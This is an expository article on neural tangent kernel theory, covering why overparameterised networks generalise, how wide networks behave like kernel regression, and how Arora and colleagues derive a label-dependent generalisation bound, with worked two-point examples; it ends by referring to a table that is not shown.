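# Neural tangent kernel generalisation bounds and the structure of data features

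## Overparameterised networks, kernels and the puzzle of generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer turns the results into a prediction. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of labelled examples.

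Most successful networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and they can usually fit even random labels. Classical statistics gives little reason to expect such a model to predict well on new data, yet these networks do. One theory explains this through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. A very wide network with suitable starting weights trains almost as if it were linear in its weights, so its training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. That method is older and much better understood, and it yields bounds on the network's error. Critics object that a kernel fixed before training cannot adapt to the patterns in the data that determine the labels.

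### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, when that example comes from the same unknown distribution as the training data. Practitioners cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between true risk and training error. A network that makes no mistakes on its training images and misclassifies 14 per cent of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

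Classical statistical learning theory bounds this gap by limiting the class of functions from which a learning algorithm picks its classifier. For a neural network, that class contains every function the architecture can compute under some setting of the weights. If the class is small enough for the number of examples, then with high probability training error and true risk are close for every function in it at once, including the one the algorithm picks. The standard measure of size for classes of yes-or-no classifiers is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

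A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) report that for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the VC dimension can reach roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. They also report that the worst-case gap between training and test error is of the order of the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. With more weights than examples, that ratio exceeds one, and the bound is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent.

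### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks are as flexible as this worst case suggests. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with a random one. They trained standard networks on these labels with the same optimiser and settings as for the true labels. The table gives the results without regularisation (the usual methods of discouraging overfitting).

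| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

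Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly and then performed at chance on the test images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for this task. Networks even fitted CIFAR-10 labels when random noise replaced the images.

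The two runs of each network use the same architecture, number of weights, optimiser and images, and differ only in their labels. Yet the gap for Inception is about 14 points with true labels and about 90 in the other run. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover both runs, so it must allow a gap of 90 points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the run with true labels. The weight count also cannot rank the networks in the table by how well they predict. The fully connected network has more weights than Inception and fits its training data just as well, but predicts far worse.

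Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates, or about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that they become n different numbers, and places one neuron's threshold just below each number. The matrix of neuron outputs on the inputs is then triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so some choice of output weights fits any given labels. Counting parameters can also understate a model's capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

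Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each training input gets a random sign, and the complexity is the agreement between these signs and the outputs of the best-matching function in the class, averaged over many draws of the signs. It is close to 1 for a class that can match any signs and close to 0 for a rigid class. Up to constant factors, it controls the largest gap between training error and true risk for any function in the class. For networks that memorise random labels it is about 1, so the resulting bound is uninformative.

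Explicit regularisation does not reconcile the classical account with how well overparameterised networks generalise. Inception reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy without it, and random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised this to 89.05 per cent. Many later explanations focus instead on the training procedure, suggesting that gradient descent tends to find certain solutions among the many that fit. Others focus on the architecture. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network drawn at random from all those with bounded weights that fit the training data, and prove that it still generalises if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues still treated the puzzle as open.

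### Kernels, with an example of two points

Linear models are the best understood case in which training favours some solutions over others, and kernels extend them to curved relationships. A feature map Φ turns each input x into a list of numbers, and the method fits a linear function of that list. The kernel is the inner product of two such lists, k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how similar two inputs are under the feature map. A standard example in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) is a power of the ordinary inner product. With the square, k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩², the features are all products of two input coordinates, so an input (a, b) becomes (a², ab, ba, b²).

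Suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their feature lists are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.64, 0.48, 0.48, 0.36), with inner product 0.64. The kernel gives the same number by squaring the inputs' inner product, 0.8, without writing out the lists, which is essential when they are very long or infinite. The Gram matrix H contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. Here it is a two-by-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.64 elsewhere.

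An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. H has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.64, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.36. The vector of labels lies along the first when the two points have equal labels, and along the second when their labels are opposite.

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ). It finds the coefficients by solving Hα = y, where H holds the similarities between training inputs and y is the list of labels. By the representer theorem, the best function has this form for a broad range of fitting problems, however many features there are. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient methods reach the same answer on a linear model if the weights start at zero and training ends with a perfect fit. The final weights are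 then a sum of the training inputs weighted by α, and they are the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

The length of that shortest vector is the norm of f in the kernel's function space. Its square is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training inputs, which for a perfect fit equals y′H⁻¹y. With the tangent kernel, this is the label complexity used in the bounds for wide networks. It can also be written as a sum over the eigenvectors of H, where each term is the squared component of y along the eigenvector divided by its eigenvalue. The squared norm is therefore 2/1.64, or about 1.22, for equal labels (1, 1) and 2/0.36, or about 5.56, for opposite labels (1, −1). It is larger for opposite labels because the function has to give different outputs for inputs that are similar under the kernel. Over all inputs of length one, the function for equal labels stays between 0.12 and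 1.10, while the function for opposite labels ranges from −1.67 to 1.67.

Norms matter for generalisation because the functions with norm at most r form a class whose size does not depend on the number of features. Bartlett and colleagues give the complexity penalty for this class as r divided by the square root of the number of examples, so even infinitely many features are harmless as long as r stays small. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many explanations of the puzzle call an individual function "simple" because its norm is low, although the classical theorems concern classes of functions. The kernel bound does apply to a class, but it remains open whether the labels can be fitted with a small r.

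Kernels present a generalisation puzzle of their own. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) reports experiments on eight datasets in which kernel machines predicted well after fitting their training data exactly, even with heavily corrupted labels. The paper proves that, for smooth kernels, the norm of such exact fits grows almost exponentially with the number of examples, which is hard to reconcile with any norm-based bound. The norm also does not allow comparison across kernels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues solved Hα = y on raw pixels and got a test error of 1.2 per cent with a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error but raised the norm to 390.

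### Two meanings of "feature"

Much of the dispute over tangent kernels depends on the difference between two uses of the word "feature". A data pattern is a regularity in the inputs, such as a shape in an image, that may or may not determine the label. A network feature is a function of the input that the network computes internally, such as the output of a hidden neuron. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) distinguish the two in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. In their model, each input is a combination of patterns from an unknown dictionary, and only some of these are relevant to the label, as rectangles might be when the task is to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. The features are the neurons' outputs. Feature learning is change in the network features during training that depends on the data and labels, and it helps when the neurons come to respond to the relevant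 patterns.

Researchers who interpret trained networks use "feature" for parts of a network that correspond to concepts a person would recognise, whereas theorists, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes, define feature learning as a change in the tangent kernel. The theorists' definition is precise, but it measures only how far the features move, not whether they improve. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the change in its tangent kernel did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones.

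In a kernel method the features are the entries of Φ(x), and the data do not change them. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, contrast kernel models, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features, with deep networks, which also adapt the features. In the two-point example, the features (a², ab, ba, b²) are chosen before any inputs are seen. But if the second training input moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), the off-diagonal entry of H falls from 0.64 to 0.36, and the minimum squared norm needed to fit opposite labels falls from 5.56 to about 3.13. So a fixed kernel's features do not depend on the data, but its Gram matrix, its norms and any bound built on them depend on the training inputs, and the norms and bounds also depend on the labels.

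In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) give a kernel account in which a sufficiently wide network generalises when its labels are easy to fit under the tangent kernel, as true labels on standard image sets are and random labels are not. Shi and colleagues object that this kernel's features ignore the data patterns that determine the label, so the account cannot explain how networks find those patterns or why they beat fixed features. The reply is that kernels do respond to the input distribution, because the distribution helps determine which functions a kernel learns from few examples and how well the task matches them. The main argument for this reply appeared earlier, in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020).

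## How a wide network comes to behave like a linear model

We chose the feature map in the two-point example, but a neural network's architecture and random starting weights determine its feature map. A smooth function is approximately linear over small enough changes in its arguments, so a network's output is approximately linear in its weights if they change little enough. We still need to prove that a very wide network can fit its training data with weight changes that small.

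### Tangent features and the kernel they define

Collect all the weights of a network into one long list w, and let w₀ be their starting values. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output on an input x by

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Φ(x)·(w − w₀).

The tangent features Φ(x) are the derivatives of the output on x with respect to each weight, evaluated at w₀. The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in x, because Φ(x) can be a complicated function of x. The linearised network is therefore a linear predictor on fixed features, with kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this the neural tangent kernel.

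The linear approximation works well when the output can change by the required amount before the derivatives change much. For example, in a toy model with a single weight w and output w², the linear formula moves the weight from 1 to 1.5 to raise the output by 1, but the true output is then 2.25 instead of 2. Starting from w = 10, it moves the weight to 10.05, and the true output is 101.0025 instead of 101. Wide networks resemble the second case because they have many weights, not because their weights are large.

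### Training in terms of predictions

Suppose gradient descent minimises the squared loss, half the sum of (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² over the training examples. Write eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ for the error on example j. In the linearised network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the sum of eⱼΦ(xⱼ), so a step of size η changes the weights by −η times that sum. Multiplying the change by Φ(x) gives the effect on the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

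change in f(x) = −η [e₁k(x, x₁) + … + eₙk(x, xₙ)].

An error on xⱼ changes the prediction on x in proportion to the kernel value between the two inputs. The errors on all n training inputs therefore follow e(t+1) = (I − ηH)e(t), where e(t) is the vector of errors at step t, η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel.

This equation does not contain the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents the step as ordinary least squares with the tangent features as the data matrix. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the n predictions, even though it is a non-convex function of the weights. Whether training succeeds depends on H, and the number of weights matters only through its effect on H. If H has no zero eigenvalue, gradient descent with a small enough step can remove any pattern of errors.

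A real network is not linear in its weights, but its predictions during training follow nearly the same equation as a linear model's. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, consider training with infinitesimally small steps. The predictions u on the training inputs then obey du/dt = H(t)(y − u) exactly, where H(t) is the Gram matrix of the derivatives at the current weights. This equation differs from the linear one only because H(t) changes during training. If H(t) stays close to its starting value, the predictions follow the linear equation closely.

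### Why the neurons of a wide network barely move

Du and colleagues proved that H(t) does stay close to its starting value in a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)],

where σ is the ReLU function and wᵣ is the weight vector of neuron r. Each wᵣ starts as a list of independent standard normal numbers, and each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the basic version of the theorem, training changes the wᵣ and leaves the aᵣ alone, and all inputs have length one.

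At initialisation, the sum contains m terms of order one with random signs. Their sum typically has size √m because most of it cancels, so dividing by √m leaves an output of order one. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if neuron r is on for x (wᵣ·x ≥ 0) and zero otherwise. The tangent features of x are therefore m blocks, each either a scaled copy of x or all zeros.

Because of the factor 1/√m in the derivative, each gradient step moves a neuron's weights by only about 1/√m. The output scales each neuron by another 1/√m, so this movement changes the output by about 1/m per neuron. The sign aᵣ appears in both the neuron's movement and its effect on the output, so it multiplies itself to give +1, and the changes do not cancel as the initial terms do. The m contributions of size 1/m therefore add up to a change of order one, which is enough to fit labels of order one.

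Small movements also leave the kernel almost unchanged. In this network, the kernel value for two training inputs is

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ × (share of neurons that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ).

Training can alter H only by switching neurons on or off for some training input. If wᵣ moves by at most R, neuron r can change state for xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ was within R of zero at the start. Since wᵣ·xᵢ starts as a standard normal number, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. With R of order 1/√m, roughly √m of the m neurons might change state for a given input. As the width grows, their share of all neurons shrinks like 1/√m, and so does the change in each entry of H.

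The neurons are sure to move little only if the error falls quickly, the error is sure to fall quickly only if H stays well away from having a zero eigenvalue, and H is sure to do so only if the neurons move little. Du and colleagues break this circle with a proof by contradiction. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix, and suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) has stayed above λ₀/2 up to some moment. Then the squared error has shrunk at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t), and each neuron has moved a total distance of at most √n‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ₀), where ‖y − u(0)‖ is the length of the initial error vector. For large enough m, this distance is too short to flip the number of neurons needed to bring the eigenvalue down to λ₀/2. There is therefore no first moment at which the eigenvalue reaches λ₀/2, so it stays above that value throughout training. The proof requires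 a very large width, which the section on conditions discusses.

Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths for 100 passes over 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, a smaller share of their neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller, as the proof predicts.

### A formula for the kernel

As the width grows, the share of neurons that are on for both inputs approaches the probability that a single random neuron is on for both. That probability has an exact value. Only the part of wᵣ in the plane through xᵢ and xⱼ affects the two signs, and because the normal distribution looks the same in every direction, this part is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle. The neuron is on for xᵢ if it points into the half circle centred on xᵢ, and on for xⱼ if it points into the half circle centred on xⱼ.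 If the angle between the inputs is θ, the half circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of a full 2π. For inputs of length one, θ = arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ), so

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

The infinite-width kernel is 1/2 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular or opposite inputs. Du and colleagues estimate that the Gram matrix of a random network of width m differs from this limit by order 1/√m at the start of training, and that training adds a further change of the same order.

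The ReLU function and the normally distributed starting weights completely determine the kernel's formula. As with any fixed kernel, the matrix H also depends on the training inputs, but not on the labels.

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) used earlier, the inner product is 0.8 and the angle is about 0.64 radians. The off-diagonal entry of H is 0.8 × 2.50/6.28, or 0.318. H therefore has eigenvalues 0.818 along (1, 1) and 0.182 along (1, −1), so this kernel too favours equal labels.

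### The speed of learning along each eigenvector

The equation e(t+1) = (I − ηH)e(t) splits into n equations, one for each eigenvector of H. At every step, the error's component along eigenvector i shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If the network's initial outputs are zero, the initial error is −y, and after t steps the error's component along eigenvector i is −(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ times that of the labels. The two-point example shows this effect with a step size of 1.

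| Labels | Eigenvalue | Error remaining after one step | Steps until error is below 1% | Label complexity y′H⁻¹y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.818 | 18.2% | 3 | 2.4 |
| (1, −1) | 0.182 | 81.8% | 23 | 11.0 |

Arora and colleagues proved that the error of a real two-layer ReLU network follows the formula to within any chosen tolerance, provided the network is wide enough, the step small enough, and the starting weights small enough to make the initial outputs nearly zero. Earlier convergence theorems, including that of Du and colleagues, bounded the speed of training using only the smallest eigenvalue, which does not depend on the labels. They therefore could not explain Zhang and colleagues' observation that networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones.

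Arora and colleagues computed H for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The eigenvalues fell off quickly, and the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, including the many with small eigenvalues, and gradient descent fitted them more slowly. Training was slower still on labels constructed to lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

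Jacot and colleagues used the same equation to explain why early stopping can help. Gradient descent fits the components with large eigenvalues first, so stopping early mainly leaves out those with small eigenvalues. If most of the label noise is in those components, this reduces overfitting.

### The trained network as kernel regression

Adding up all the weight changes from the first step to the last gives the final linearised network. The errors form a geometric series in I − ηH, and the sum of the series contains H⁻¹. The result is

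f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)H⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network's output before training, f₀(X) is the list of those outputs on the training inputs, and k(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input. The network has performed kernel regression on the difference between the labels and its initial guesses. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the initial guesses disappear on averaging over random starting weights, since standard initialisations give outputs with mean zero. What is left is k(x, X)H⁻¹y, the average prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks after unlimited training.

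The same sum gives the total distance that the weights travel. If the initial outputs are zero, the square of this distance is the label complexity y′H⁻¹y at any width. For the opposite labels in the table, the distance is √11.0, or about 3.3. In a network of 10,000 neurons, that movement is spread over all the neurons, so the typical one moves by 0.033, while its starting weight vector has length about 1.4. The generalisation bound starts from the total distance.

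The predictor is also linear in the labels, apart from the initial guesses. For a test input (0.6, 0.8) and the two training points above, the formula gives a prediction of −0.22y₁ + 1.02y₂. The prediction is 0.79 with labels (1, 1) and −1.24 with labels (1, −1). With the sum of these labels, (2, 0), it is −0.45, the sum of the two predictions. In general, the network's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with coefficients that depend on the training inputs and the test input but not on the labels.

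The prediction is linear in the labels, but this does not make it linear in the input, and a classifier that takes the sign of the prediction is not linear in the labels. The labels determine the outcome of the vote but cannot change which inputs count as similar. For example, the weights of the vote are the same whichever single coordinate of the input the labels depend on. The prediction remains linear in the labels throughout training, because stopping after t steps only replaces H⁻¹ with another matrix that depends on H, η and t.

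The simple formula for the predictor, and therefore its linearity in the labels, depends on the squared loss. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that wide networks also behave linearly in their weights under other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

### Deep networks

Jacot and colleagues had treated networks of any depth. They let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another and proved that the tangent kernel at the start of training, which is random in a finite network, converges to a deterministic limit. This limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that the kernel then stays constant during training over any fixed period. This second proof assumes a smoother nonlinearity than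 ReLU, although they suggest that they made the assumption for convenience. Du and colleagues' theorem covers only two-layer networks, but it applies to ReLU networks of finite width and to unlimited training time.

The limiting kernel can be computed layer by layer. Write Σ for the covariance between a layer's inputs to its neurons on x and x′ at initialisation, and Σ̇ for the average product of the neurons' slopes on the two inputs. Each added layer turns the kernel Θ of the shallower network into

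Θ(new) = Θ(old) × Σ̇ + Σ(new).

The last term comes from training the top layer, and the product comes from training everything below it. Du and colleagues' basic network trains only the lower layer, so only the product remains. The slope of ReLU is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so Σ̇ is the probability that a neuron is on for both inputs. The product is therefore the arccosine formula, up to a scaling constant.

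Lee and colleagues proved that, with probability close to one, the outputs of a network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training. The result applies when all hidden layers have width m, the learning rate is small enough, and the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue on the training set. In experiments with three-hidden-layer ReLU networks on 128 MNIST images, the kernel's relative change after about 131,000 steps was closer to 1/m than to the theorem's bound of order 1/√m.

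They also compared networks with their linearisations. One was a wide residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearisation. The gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the number of training examples and shrank with width, so a width that is sufficient for 256 images may not be for 50,000. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could also widen late in training. These experiments support the linear description for particular wide networks, but do not show that networks of ordinary width and learning rate behave the same way.

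The infinite-width kernel can become useless as a network gets deeper. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, let the width go to infinity first and then increased the number of layers. The kernel converged to one that gives the same value to every pair of distinct inputs, and so contains almost no information about which inputs resemble each other. For most starting variances, the convergence is exponentially fast in the depth, but it is much slower for a special choice known as the edge of chaos, at which information about the input survives through many layers. On MNIST, the linearised model learned at 3 layers and, with edge-of-chaos variances, at 30 layers, but at 300 layers it did no better than chance. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent still trained the 300-layer network from the edge of chaos, so linearisation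 cannot account for what very deep networks of this kind learn.

### How the theory is presented in 2026

Recent reviews treat the tangent kernel as one well-understood limit of wide networks, not as a general model of them. Zhao describes the convergence result as a controlled theorem in a particular limit and notes that conclusions about test error require further assumptions. Halverson objects that hidden representations stay near their starting values in this limit, which "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the kernel regime with the mean-field limit, another infinite-width limit. There the output is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m, the learning rate is changed to match, and the neurons move substantially. They credit the kernel with exact training dynamics, provable convergence and practical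 uses such as predicting whether an architecture will train. But they conclude that it cannot describe how internal representations adapt, because the kernel does not change.

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues described this differently, noting that each hidden neuron's output changes less as the width grows, but that the collective change is significant and allows the lower layers to learn. The two-layer network shows that the two descriptions are compatible. Each of its m neurons changes its output on a given input by about 1/√m, so the vector of hidden outputs changes by a vector of length about one. Since the hidden representation itself has length about √m, it hardly changes relative to its size, and the similarity between the representations of two inputs stays almost the same. The network's output still changes by order one because the small changes all line up with the signs aᵣ. The lower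 layer therefore contributes to the fit without producing new network features.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that with one hidden layer the representation stays random and fixed, but proposes another definition of features for wide networks, under which they do evolve during training. Under this new definition, the tangent kernel is still constant, and the predictor trained with squared loss is still linear in the labels.

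## From the fixed kernel to a generalisation bound

Gradient descent moves the weights of a very wide network about √(y′H⁻¹y) from their random starting values. Arora and colleagues turned this distance into a bound on test error. Their theorem concerns the two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons, whose lower layer gradient descent trains until the network fits n examples almost perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a fresh example is at most

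√(2y′H⁻¹y / n) + a remainder of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n),

where H is the infinite-width Gram matrix and λ₀ is a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue. The width m does not appear, so once the network is wide enough, adding neurons does not weaken the guarantee.

The theorem assumes that all inputs have length 1 and all labels lie between −1 and 1. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, equal 0 when the prediction matches the label, and change by no more than the prediction does. The network must be extremely wide, and its starting weights must have a standard deviation κ well below 1.

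### The distance the weights travel

Write Z for the matrix whose n columns are the tangent features of the training inputs, so that H = Z′Z. If the linearised network's outputs start at zero, training moves its weights by ZH⁻¹y in total. The squared length of this movement is y′H⁻¹Z′ZH⁻¹y, which simplifies to the label complexity y′H⁻¹y.

The weights of a real network move slightly further. Some neurons switch on or off during training, which changes Z, and the Gram matrix of a finite network differs a little from its infinite-width limit. The extra distance from these two effects shrinks to zero as the width grows. The starting outputs are also not exactly zero, so the weights must move further to cancel them. This added distance is proportional to κ, which is why the theorem needs small starting weights.

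The labels enter the bound at this step. Du and colleagues had already shown that no neuron moves more than about n/(√m λ₀). Over all m neurons, this limits the total distance to order n/λ₀, which is the same for every labelling and far too large to be useful. The distance √(y′H⁻¹y) is much shorter when the labels lie mainly along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues.

### How well nearby networks fit random labels

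The trained network belongs to the class of all networks whose weights lie within distance B of the starting values, where B is about √(y′H⁻¹y). To find the Rademacher complexity of this class, draw random signs ε₁, …, εₙ for the training inputs. In the linearised network, moving the weights by v changes the output on x by v·Φ(x), so the average agreement with the signs changes by

(1/n) v·[ε₁Φ(x₁) + … + εₙΦ(xₙ)].

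The best v of length B points in the direction of the sum in brackets, and the agreement is then B/n times the length of that sum. Each Φ(xᵢ) has squared length about 1/2, because about half the neurons are on for any given input and each contributes 1/m. The signs are random, so the cross terms cancel on average and the sum typically has length √(n/2). The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most about B/√(2n). The starting outputs do not depend on the signs, so they contribute nothing on average.

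The number of weights drops out because a wider network has more tangent features but each one is smaller. The training inputs matter in this step only through the lengths of their tangent feature vectors, which are nearly the same for all inputs of length one. The arrangement of the inputs and their labels affects the bound only through the distance B.

The linear calculation fails for a neuron that switches on or off, so Arora and colleagues also limit how far any single neuron may move, to a distance R of order 1/√m. Without this limit, the class would include networks that concentrate the whole distance B in a few neurons and behave very differently from their linearisations. The limit ensures that only a small share of the neurons can switch, as in the proof by Du and colleagues. Their total effect on the complexity is of order R²√m/κ, which goes to zero as the width grows.

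### From the class to the test loss

By a standard theorem, test loss exceeds training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus a term of order 1/√n, with high probability and simultaneously for every function in the class. Doubling the complexity term √(y′H⁻¹y/2n) gives √(2y′H⁻¹y/n), the leading term of the bound. The training loss adds at most 1/√n.

This theorem applies only to a class chosen before the data, whereas B depends on the training labels. Arora and colleagues therefore apply it to balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to about √(n/λ₀), and then use the smallest ball that contains the trained network. Covering all these radii at once adds only the logarithm in the remainder. The balls are centred on the random starting weights, where the tangent features do not depend on the data, so the data only determine which ball is used.

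For labels of ±1, the same bound also applies to the classification error. The proof uses a loss that equals 1 when the output has the wrong sign and falls steadily to 0 as an output with the right sign grows from 0 to 1, so the average loss is at least the classification error.

### Two inputs at 60 degrees

Take two inputs of length one at an angle of 60 degrees. Their inner product is 1/2, and the arccosine formula gives an off-diagonal kernel value of 1/2 × (2π/3)/(2π) = 1/6. The Gram matrix is

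H = [[1/2, 1/6], [1/6, 1/2]],

with eigenvalue 2/3 along (1, 1) and 1/3 along (1, −1). The label complexity is 2/(2/3) = 3 for equal labels and 2/(1/3) = 6 for opposite labels. With n = 2, the leading term of the bound is √3 ≈ 1.73 for equal labels and √6 ≈ 2.45 for opposite ones. Both exceed 1, the largest possible loss, so with two examples the bound shows only that opposite labels are harder to learn.

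More data can make the bound informative. If we replace each input with a tight cluster of 500 near-copies that share its label, almost the same function still fits all the labels. For opposite labels, the label complexity therefore stays close to 6 while n rises to 1,000, so the leading term falls to √(12/1,000), or about 0.11.

In general, when the labels are ±1, y′H⁻¹y/n is a weighted average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of H. The weights are the squared components of the labels along the eigenvectors, divided by n. The leading term is below 1 only if this average is below 1/2. The diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and only a few can be much larger. A useful bound therefore requires the labels to be concentrated on the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, as in the clustered example.

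Random labels do not have this structure. Averaged over random labellings, the label complexity is the sum of 1/λ, which is at least 2n because the eigenvalues add up to n/2. The square of the leading term is therefore at least 4 on average, for any inputs and any sample size. For the two inputs above it averages 4.5. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a network that memorises random labels, which is correct because such a network predicts at chance.

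### Images with true, random and mixed labels

Arora and colleagues tested the bound on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled every image to length one, used labels of ±1, and trained a network of 10,000 hidden neurons with full-batch gradient descent until the loss converged. They then repeated the training, replacing a growing share of the labels in both the training and test data with random ones.

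The leading term was much larger for random labels than for true ones, and it rose with the test error as the share of random labels increased. It depends only on the training inputs and labels, so one can calculate it before training a network. Most earlier bounds that account for the labels depend on the trained network's weights.

The leading term tracks the trend of the error better than the error's size. If each label is flipped with probability q, the argument for purely random labels shows that the square of the leading term is at least 16q(1 − q) on average. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, this is 1.44, so the bound is typically above 1 however many examples there are. A classifier that learned the true rule would be wrong on only 10 per cent of equally noisy test labels. The bound is this loose because it assumes that the network fits every label, including the flipped ones,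 and the weights must move far to fit noise.

### Polynomials with bounded label complexity

The bound guarantees learning if the label complexity stays below a fixed number as n grows, since the leading term then shrinks like 1/√n. Arora and colleagues proved that this happens for labels of the form y = α(β·x)ᵖ, where β is a fixed vector and p is 1 or any even number. For such labels,

√(y′H⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ,

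for any number of training inputs of length one, no two of them parallel.

The proof expands the kernel in powers of the inner product t = x·x′:

k(x, x′) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …

As with the squared kernel in the first section, the features behind tᵖ are all products of p input coordinates. The function (β·x)ᵖ is linear in these products, with a weight vector of length ‖β‖ᵖ. The kernel scales each product by the square root of the coefficient of tᵖ, so the weights must be divided by the same factor. The coefficient of an even power p is at least 1/(2π(p − 1)²), which gives the factor 3p after rounding up. Odd powers above 1 are missing from the expansion, so the theorem does not cover cubic labels.

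Label complexity also obeys a triangle inequality, so the square root for a sum of two labellings is at most the sum of the two square roots. The theorem therefore extends to sums of such polynomials and, through Taylor series, to smooth functions such as the cosine. The table applies the theorem to a unit vector u and ignores the remainder term.

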